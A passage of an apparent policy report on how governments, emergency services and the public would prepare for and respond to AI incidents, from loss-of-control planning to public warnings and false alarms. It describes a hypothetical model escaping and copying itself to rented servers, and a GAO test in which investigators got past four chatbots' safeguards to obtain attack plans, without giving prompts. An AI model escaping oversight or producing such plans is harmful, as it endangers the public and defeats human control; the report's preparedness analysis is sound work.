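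*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, considered cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. It divided the response into detection, escalation (deciding that an event is an emergency and alerting the right people) and containment. A few months later, the think tank CNAS published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), which compared the White House's plans for AI with what CNAS believed the government would need to notice a danger, change policy quickly and limit the damage.

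The widest review is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 countries. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at two Beijing institutions led the writing. The review scores each country on 22 indicators, using public information available by 31 August 2026. Most countries scored relatively well on institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the scores rely on public information, a country with a good but secret emergency plan would score badly, while an impressive published plan might score well even if nobody had rehearsed it.

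The table separates the gaps that more information could close from the rest.

| Review | Missing information | Missing staff, authority or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No regular interviews with developers' employees; no inspectors on site | No specialist emergency unit or trained hotline; unclear division of responsibility |
| GAO, 2024 | Few records of how infrastructure uses AI or what has gone wrong | Too little time; incomplete federal guidance |
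| Somani and colleagues | Little independent checking of developers' tests and monitoring | No agreed threshold for declaring an emergency; unproven methods of containment |
| CNAS | Voluntary sharing that may not last | Expertise concentrated in a few companies; weak links among agencies |
| World Internet Conference | Weak incident reporting and cross-border exchange | Weak emergency response and few international exercises |

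Every review found that governments lacked information, but developers weren't always withholding it. In the GAO's case, nobody had yet gathered it. Somani and colleagues also found that containing an escaped system would require technical advances, so a developer could share everything it knew and still be unable to tell a government how to stop its model.

The point about thresholds looks stronger after the events of 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the suspicious network scanning, but no rule required them to treat it as an emergency.

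### Planning for capabilities

Governments usually prepare by ranking dangers according to likelihood and harm. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. A good forecast may not be enough even for a familiar danger. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year.

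Defence and homeland security planners already use capability-based planning, a method for working out what a government would need to be able to do across many possible emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI in five steps.

1. They choose broad classes of threat: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attack, AI-assisted cyberattack, and a small group using AI to seize power.
2. Within each class, they look for scenarios that differ on three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Three features give eight combinations, so a full library for four classes would hold 32 scenarios.
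3. They write each capability as an action and its target, such as "contain" and "compute", and arrive at 65 important ones.
4. For each scenario, they ask whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
5. They choose a rule for setting priorities and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

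An invented example with four scenarios shows why the rule matters.

| Capability | A fault makes utilities' agents close valves | Thieves run a stolen model abroad | An unreleased model copies itself to rented servers | Criminals use a downloaded model against hospitals | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies together under one lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Reach the developer's duty engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
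| Run essential services by hand | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Order a cloud company to shut down servers | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |

Stopping a model that copies itself requires the power to shut down servers. A government that could fund only two capabilities, and chose those useful in the most scenarios, would pick the first two and lack this power. It might be easy to establish in law beforehand but very hard to establish within hours during a crisis.

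The pilot study found a similar pattern. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome of a crisis, bringing institutions together qualified in just 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot had no substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be

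0.9^12 ≈ 28%.

To raise it to 90%, each would have to work about 99% of the time, so a wrong phone number could matter as much as a missing technology.

The pilot covers only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the research team gave the ratings itself, with at most two ratings for each, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative. Because every scenario counts equally, the results also depend on which scenarios were chosen rather than on a forecast of how likely each one is. The American government once based its list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and ended up with a list suited to terrorism. The researchers' three features make such a bias easier to see. They also preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same place, so their library probably gives extra weight to containment.

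### A model that copies itself

The third scenario in the example comes from Mengesha and colleagues. They point out that, without estimating how likely such an escape is, a government can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need. The table adds what the government would need from the developer. Its entries are inferred from the scenario, and nobody has tested them in an exercise.

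| What the government must do | Without the developer's data | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the model has escaped | Fails, unless a cloud company or a victim notices | Staff who take the call at any hour |
| Recognise a copy on someone else's servers | Mostly fails, since outsiders have never seen the model | Tools to search for it |
| Judge what the model might do next | Fails, because the test results are private | Specialists who can read them |
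| Shut down the servers | Works if someone else has found them | Legal power over cloud companies, and help from other countries |
| Keep water and power running | Mostly works | Manual controls and trained crews |
| Tell the public what to do | Works for visible effects, such as a power cut | A trusted official and a channel |
| Decide that the emergency is over | Fails if nobody knows how many copies existed | Continued monitoring |

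The failures are mostly at the beginning and end of the emergency. In between, a government could do a good deal with ordinary powers and equipment. An official would need both the developer's data, to know which of the cloud company's servers to shut down, and authority over the company.

A regulator could hold a sealed file on each internal model and open it in an emergency. The file would contain the model's test results, a way to recognise its weights and an on-call contact. It would be a tempting target for thieves, and the developer would have to update it whenever the model changed.

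### China's four phases

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Under its Emergency Response Law, officials work in four phases: they prepare for and try to prevent emergencies, monitor for early signs, respond, and rebuild. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that call for public monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 published guidelines that apply the four phases to companies offering generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and call for companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

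The American arrangements began with companies' voluntary policies and state laws that require reports after certain harms. China's system starts from public authorities that already have responsibilities and resources, so it is clear who should take charge, and an official who has coordinated a flood response would at least know which ministries to call.

But that official can't learn from the plan what a particular model can do. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk during development are underdeveloped. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't published the results. Zhang and colleagues want the government to require developers to run such tests and to adopt policies committing them to specific safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold. They compare their proposal to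 fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it would improve the first two phases but leave the response itself largely unchanged.

### When prevention fails

American and European developers have already written policies of this kind, with the weaknesses that auditors found. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that these policies concentrate on preventing disaster inside one company and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed. He accepts that prevention deserves the most effort, but doubts that it can be perfect. If safeguards stopped each of 100 independent threats with 99% reliability, the chance that at least one got through would still be

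1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Mengesha thinks companies have too little reason to fill the gap, because a company bears the cost of hiring emergency staff or slowing a release, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Companies may also prefer to keep their plans vague so they can decide later.

He proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, utilities and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then compare the plans. Suppose a developer expects the cloud company to cut off an escaped model within an hour, but the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible on its own. Without the registry, neither company would discover the conflict until the emergency.

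The scenarios could be public while the detailed responses stay confidential, so that attackers can't study the responses. A plan may still be worthless if the company doesn't follow it, so Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds and forfeit them if they don't act when the conditions they set are met. That could backfire, because the risk of losing money would tempt companies to promise little or set conditions that are hard to meet. Comparing the plans seems the most valuable part, and governments could start doing that without the bonds.

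### Attack plans from chatbots

Fire and ambulance services gained a more immediate reason to think about AI in November 2026, when the GAO revealed that its investigators had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they gave two of the chatbots a mass-casualty scenario and the other two a power-grid scenario. All four put up some resistance, but the investigators got round it and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After research, site visits and talks with experts, they judged the resulting plans largely viable.

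Much of the information was already on the internet. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the GAO believes the chatbots cut weeks or months of planning to hours and suggested ideas that basic research would not easily have found, but it didn't measure either effect. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. Some of the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps. The investigators supplied some of the material themselves, and they ran too few tests to compare the companies or estimate how often an ordinary user would succeed.

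The tests needed no privileged access. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) notes that the developers didn't know about the tests, so they could not prepare. But the companies had changed their products by the time the findings came out. OpenAI told the GAO that it had given a newer model the requests that produced 325 of the responses, and that this model generally refused more of them. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this claim.

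Carey (2026) told the fire service about the report on the day of its release, in *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders*. The attacks resemble ones that crews already train for, so the obvious response is to rehearse mass-casualty plans and check that dispatch centres, ambulances and hospitals can manage through a long power cut. Crews don't seem to need new equipment. If AI really shortens the planning, police may have fewer chances to stop an attack beforehand, and crews should expect less warning. Attackers would still need time to collect materials, which a chatbot can't do for them.

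The GAO published the general types of attack but withheld the prompts, the methods of bypassing safeguards and the names of the chatbots that produced each plan. This suits responders well, since an ambulance crew needs to know what kind of injuries to expect but doesn't need the prompts. It is less helpful to a buyer who wants to know which company's safeguards failed worst, though four tests could not have shown that even if the names had been published.

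### Emergency services as customers

Emergency services also buy AI tools, often without the information they need to judge them. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an American emergency call centre, serving a city of 900,000 people, that had adopted a system for translating text messages to and from 55 languages. The staff had received no test results from the supplier and had no process for checking the translations. The supplier advertised that it used Microsoft's technology, and staff said Microsoft gave them no access to the model or its training data. Even after repeated enquiries, the researchers could not be certain what kind of model it was.

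The researchers visited in September 2025 with two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. The system was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet, and the colleague who tested it wasn't sure how to type Devanagari. People who texted the centre would not have known that a machine was translating, so they would have had no reason to use simpler words or call instead.

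The study covers one visit to one centre and doesn't report that anyone came to harm. Staff also told the researchers they always prefer a voice call, for which the city provides human interpreters. Still, two people found the problems in an afternoon, and they needed only some familiarity with how residents write, not access to the model's weights.

An emergency centre could do much of this checking itself. If a system badly mistranslates 5% of ordinary messages in some language, a test with 60 messages has a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them:

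1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

Testing all 55 languages would be a large project for the centre, which would need speakers of each one for a few hours. The supplier could run the tests once and give the results to every customer. A city could require these results before buying, which might help its callers more than a public system card for the underlying model.

Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, introduced a chatbot to answer questions about wildfires. A poor answer about evacuation could make an emergency worse. In PBS SoCal's *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot. Don't ask it about evacuation orders*, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says agencies should expect to evaluate such a system as part of any pilot.

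### Private exercises and public ones

AI companies are also rehearsing for a disaster, but apparently for its aftermath. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. According to NDTV's summary of her report, they are mainly considering a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water, and several people in the industry expect a major incident within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

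*AI companies plot "the day after"* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of Curi's article, reports that the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Companies may have other drills for the technical side, like the one Z.ai described to the Future of Life Institute. But Curi mentions no regulator, utility or fire service among the participants. If they are absent, the companies will learn how they might answer Congress, but utilities such as water companies still won't know whom to call in a disaster.

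Government participation in exercises with AI companies is mostly a recommendation so far. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for regular drills. CNAS recommends exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profits, and wants AI companies to help update the federal playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. Britain has a review process that could be used for something similar. Mengesha and colleagues report that its 2026 review covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a team that tried to find weaknesses in the assessment. Because that review covers emergencies of every kind, it could show whether officials can evacuate a town but would reveal little about whether they could respond to an AI model that had escaped human control.

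### What a rehearsal can measure

Exercises are a good way to find ordinary faults in an organisation. If Services Australia had sent a dummy warning to its own public inbox in the spring of 2026, it could have discovered that staff might take a day and a half to open it, without anyone having to predict an AI intrusion. A drill can also reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that the only person who knows how to disconnect an AI agent is on holiday.

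A scripted exercise is a poor way to show how an AI system would behave, because someone has to write the system's part. A government that writes it without the developer's data will train people to respond to its own guess. A company has better data but may choose a scenario that its safeguards can handle. Participants also know that the emergency is simulated and will end on schedule.

Expert judgement has a similar limitation. A panel can say whether an agency has a legal power or enough staff, because those are facts about the present. When its members rate how well containment would work against a system nobody has built, they may agree only because they have read the same papers. The reviews are therefore more credible about missing contacts and unclear authority than about which catastrophe to expect.

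Exercises could also measure how much the developer's information is worth. A regulator could run the same valve failure in many control rooms, with half of the operators able to ask the developer's engineers for help and the other half on their own, and record how long each takes to regain control. If the times typically vary by s minutes around the average, and the regulator wants a good chance of detecting a difference of d minutes, it needs roughly

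16·s² ÷ d²

control rooms in each group. With a variation of 15 minutes and a difference of 10, that is 36 in each. The 72 utilities could complete this in a few months. The result would hold only for the fault in the script, so the regulator would need to repeat the exercise with a failure that the engineers had not seen before.

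## How the public uses technical warnings

Operators and fire crews can rehearse their response to a failing AI agent, but most residents will first hear of one from a warning. They may then need technical knowledge themselves, or they may only need to hear from trustworthy people who have it. Officials have often doubted that the public can cope with either, because they expect bad news to cause panic.

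### The fear of panic

In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, officials in New Orleans hide a deadly disease from the public to avoid panic while they race to contain it. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated this plot ever since. In real life, the company that ran Three Mile Island understated the accident even to the government to limit panic, and the Japanese official Goshi Hosono gave a similar reason for the delay in publishing Japan's radiation maps.

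Sociologists who study disasters think this fear is mostly mistaken. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) uses the word in its ordinary sense of excessive fear that makes people act recklessly to save themselves, often at the expense of others, and looks at cases where one would expect it. In 1977, a fire at a crowded supper club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Customers lined up calmly at the exits. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once the smoke and flames reached them, but they didn't attack the people in front. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. In 1999, an airliner caught fire after landing in a storm in Arkansas. Passengers who could barely see or breathe stood in single file, and some stopped to free a woman trapped under a row of seats.

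E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told Clarke that he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of panic from nearly 700 field studies. Quarantelli's *The Sociology of Panic* (2001) re-examines the best-known evidence of mass panic, the 1938 American radio play about an invasion from Mars. Only about 12% of the audience thought it might be real news, and the stories of people fleeing came from sensational newspaper reports. Swedish researchers later surveyed the audience of a fictitious radio report of a nuclear accident. The press had described widespread panic, but fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled. Since most listeners didn't believe the report, the survey is better evidence about the press than about how people respond to warnings they believe.

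Officials' fear of panic can itself cause harm. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) distinguish between elites who fear panic, those who cause it and those who panic themselves, using examples from the 2001 anthrax attacks. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive". For example, people who catch officials giving false reassurance may stop believing them. Clarke describes how the US Army, while destroying old chemical weapons, claimed that nothing could escape. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, the Army insisted that the public had been in no danger. Researchers found that many people distrusted the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that they might not believe a real warning.

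The evidence that panic is rare has limits. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters systematically enough to prove it statistically, and in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003) he qualifies the claim with "at least in the United States". The definition of panic is also narrow. It excludes a family that calmly drives away when it doesn't need to, but thousands of such families can block a road that ambulances need. Far more people left the area around Three Mile Island than the governor had advised to leave.

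Financial crises are a more serious exception, and Quarantelli explicitly leaves them out. A depositor who hears that AI agents have got into a bank's systems may sensibly withdraw her money before others do, and if enough depositors do the same, even a sound bank can fail. Officials therefore have a better reason to delay a warning about a bank than one about a water supply. Even then, they might need only a few hours' delay to arrange deposit guarantees.

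### What a good warning contains

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviews more than 200 studies for the US government. According to the review, people respond usefully to a warning only if they hear it, understand it, believe it, realise that it applies to them, decide what to do and manage to do it. A warning can fail at any of these steps, and much depends on how officials word it.

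A good message covers five things:

- **Source.** People are most likely to believe a mixed group, such as a mayor, scientists and the Red Cross.
- **Hazard.** The message should explain how the danger could hurt people. "The dam may break" is too little without the height and speed of the water.
- **Place.** It should name streets or landmarks, and tell people outside the area why they are safe.
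- **Time.** People need to know how long they have to act.
- **Action.** "Get to high ground" is vague, but "ground higher than the top of City Hall" is something people can check.

Mileti and Sorensen found that people in danger want more information, although officials often keep warnings short because they think the public will lose interest. When a message leaves gaps, people fill them from friends, neighbours and rumours. Even when a message is complete, most people look for confirmation before they act. They are also unlikely to follow an instruction unless the message gives a reason that makes sense to them. Residents therefore need some technical knowledge in an emergency, though one sentence may be enough.

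The invented alert below, from the regional utility in the first section, fails on nearly every point:

> An AI-enabled system is behaving unusually and affecting some customers. We are investigating and ask you to stay alert.

A version that meets the criteria, also invented, is longer:

> This is a joint warning from Northern Regional Water and the county health department at 3:40 a.m. on Tuesday. The AI agent that controls our valves has shut off part of the northern district. Water pressure is low between River Road and the railway line, and low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes. If you live there, boil tap water for at least one minute before you drink it or cook with it. Start now and continue until we announce that test results are clear. Our staff have disconnected the agent and are opening the valves by hand. We don't yet know why it closed them. Homes south of the railway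 line are safe because they have a separate supply. We will give another update at 5 a.m. on county radio and on our website.

The utility and the health department could write all of this without the AI developer's help, unless they also wanted to tell residents whether neighbouring towns have the same fault.

If officials leave out the word "AI" to avoid alarming people, they risk being disbelieved about the rest. Mileti and Sorensen warn that this can happen when people suspect they aren't hearing the whole truth. A better precaution is to add what the agent cannot do, for example that it has no connection to the gas supply. In the emergencies for which Mileti and Sorensen had figures, a median of 38% of those warned first heard informally, from people such as relatives and neighbours. These second-hand warnings are more likely to be wrong when people already have mistaken ideas about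 the hazard, and many people's ideas about AI come from films.

Real alerts often omit basic information. Grist quotes a flood alert from a New Mexico county that told people to "EVACUATE NOW" without identifying the sender, the flooded area or who should leave. Software from the start-up EM1, which uses research on effective alerts, rewrote it within seconds, but left blanks for the location and the evacuation area because it lacked that information. In Alabama, a chatbot gave an emergency manager an inaccurate graphic of the winds from an approaching hurricane. An office that relies on AI to write its warnings should also keep paper templates, in case the emergency is a fault in the model it uses.

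### False alarms

If developers warn people early, some of their warnings will prove wrong. Mileti and Sorensen noted that about 70% of hurricane evacuations turn out to be unnecessary, yet people still leave when the next storm approaches. They thought false alarms do little damage as long as officials explain them, but that frequent, unexplained ones would weaken the response if acting on them was costly.

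The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. They used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of one factor from others. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. A tornado that would otherwise kill ten people would therefore be expected to kill about 11 to 13.

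Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't observe whether people had taken shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action, but they didn't tend to think false alarms were more common. People may pick up a local habit of ignoring warnings without knowing how often the warnings are wrong. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from other counties in ways the researchers didn't measure.

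Trainor and colleagues also note that the National Weather Service has no routine way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. This could partly explain why the findings differ, since Mileti and Sorensen thought false alarms were harmless only when officials explained them. AI developers could explain false alarms more easily, because they can send a follow-up to the same people they warned.

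An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Before each night, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most students also received advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached a certain level. The researchers varied that level between groups and showed some students the chance of frost along with the advice.

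LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the number of warnings and false alarms each group received. The last two columns of the table follow from those counts and the prices. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights with a warning | False alarms | Frosts with no warning | Cost of always following the advice |
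|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The best advice produced false alarms 64% of the time. An adviser who warned less readily could cut that to 53%, but would miss 11 of the 18 frosts.

*How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) describes an analysis of 354 students who received weather advice. Students whose advice had a false-alarm rate of 68% followed it less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions than those whose advice had a rate of 64%, an effect the researchers called moderate. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. Stating the chance of frost improved both, and helped more than reducing false alarms.

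In an earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation, students who received advice together with the chance of frost made the wrong choice 34% of the time, compared with 41% for a control group. Advice alone had been almost useless in a previous round. Students followed it for an average of three nights before ignoring it, and explaining how the computer reached its recommendations didn't help.

The tornado study and the experiment differ on how much reducing false alarms would help. Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall in the national false-alarm rate between 1986 and 2004 reduced tornado deaths by 4% to 11%, while the students hardly responded to a small reduction in false alarms. The students risked only virtual money and a small prize and saw the result of each choice at once, whereas people in a tornado risk their lives but have far fewer chances to learn from their choices.

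Both studies suggest that forecasters can't solve the problem just by warning less often. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice, so accepting shorter notice in exchange for fewer false alarms would save few lives. Forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for issuing warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now miss more tornadoes and give people less notice, though Simmons still sees merit in reducing false alarms.

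A stated probability also lets people apply the cost-loss rule to their own circumstances. A dialysis clinic, which needs large amounts of clean water, might act on a 5% chance that the supply will fail, while an office might wait for 50%. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past forecasts, but a developer that announces a 10% chance of its agents failing tonight has almost no record to check. Recipients should know that the developer's figure is only an informed guess.

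### Wanting information and using it

Surveys provide good evidence that people want to know more about AI, but weaker evidence that they would use the information. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults. Nearly half said they had heard or read a lot about AI. 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

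Many people also distrust the organisations that would have to inform them. In another Pew survey, of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew asked about conduct and competence in general, so someone who distrusts an AI company might still believe its warning about a particular fault.

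Gallup came closer to asking who should hold technical knowledge when it polled 3,128 US adults in spring 2025 on who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts were the most popular choice, at 72%, well ahead of the government and the companies. Gallup also asked whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%.

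This is strong support for compulsory safety rules, but none of these questions was about whether companies should have to publish their test results. A person could want strict rules and be content for an inspector to read the results in private. Answering a survey also takes little effort, and most end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues didn't know about the system cards they could already read.

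The students in the road-salting experiment had no training in meteorology, yet they made better decisions when they saw the chance of frost. They had the figure in front of them when they decided and knew what each choice would cost, whereas a resident with a system card has neither advantage. People's failure to read technical documents is therefore weak evidence that they can't use technical information.

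### People who turn reports into action

Someone has to find the useful figure in a 200-page report and put it where people will see it. Mileti and Sorensen assign much of this work to local emergency managers, who often struggle with it. For example, a sheriff deciding whether to sound a siren after a chemical release may not know the difference between an individual dose and a population dose. Scientists watching a volcano may report tremors when an official needs to know which road the lava will reach and when. Mileti and Sorensen advise officials to meet the people who detect hazards before an emergency and agree on when and how to make contact.

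Many AI faults are first detected by the developer, and few county officials have ever met an AI developer. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that public bodies cannot shift their responsibility to suppliers and should decide in advance who does what. A county could begin by asking each of its utilities who supplies its AI agents and who would answer the phone at night.

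Journalists can reach people whom officials have missed. A television reporter alerted the town of Athens, Texas, to its fertiliser depot, and Reuters uncovered the attack on the German wiki. But the stories journalists choose are a poor guide to the size of a risk. Xavier treats media reports of AI incidents as a useful early signal, while noting that coverage varies by theme and doesn't measure harm. Journalists can also create a false picture, as when Swedish reporters described a panic that hadn't happened. Academics corrected that account only after carrying out a survey.

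Insurers turn technical risk into prices and conditions. A utility manager who would never open a system card will probably read the terms of the company's liability insurance. If the insurer demanded a yearly test of the manual controls, the manager would have a reason to run it even without understanding how the model might fail. Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have an incentive to find out the facts. But they can instead refuse to cover what they don't understand, and a manager who reads such an exclusion learns that insurers are worried but not what to repair. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

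Relying on intermediaries could leave the public dependent on a handful of experts. Few organisations can test frontier models, and the companies choose most of the evaluators who get inside. Mileti and Sorensen found that people believe a warning more readily when several sources confirm it, but this confidence is justified only if the sources have checked separately. Suppose that a mayor, a professor and a journalist each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they reached their conclusions independently, the chance that all three are wrong is

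0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If all three are repeating the same statement from the developer, the figure is still 10%, even though residents seem to have heard the statement from three different people.

It is normal to depend on experts, and few people could check the bacteria count in their own tap water. This dependence is safer when experts can contradict one another, as foreign analysts did over Chernobyl. They can do so only if more than one group has the underlying evidence.

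Residents also need a way to decide whom to believe. They can understand who pays an evaluator, whether the company may edit the findings and how earlier warnings turned out, even though they can't judge the evaluator's methods. If an official publishes a list of past warnings, including the false alarms and the reasons for them, residents can assess it without any knowledge of AI.
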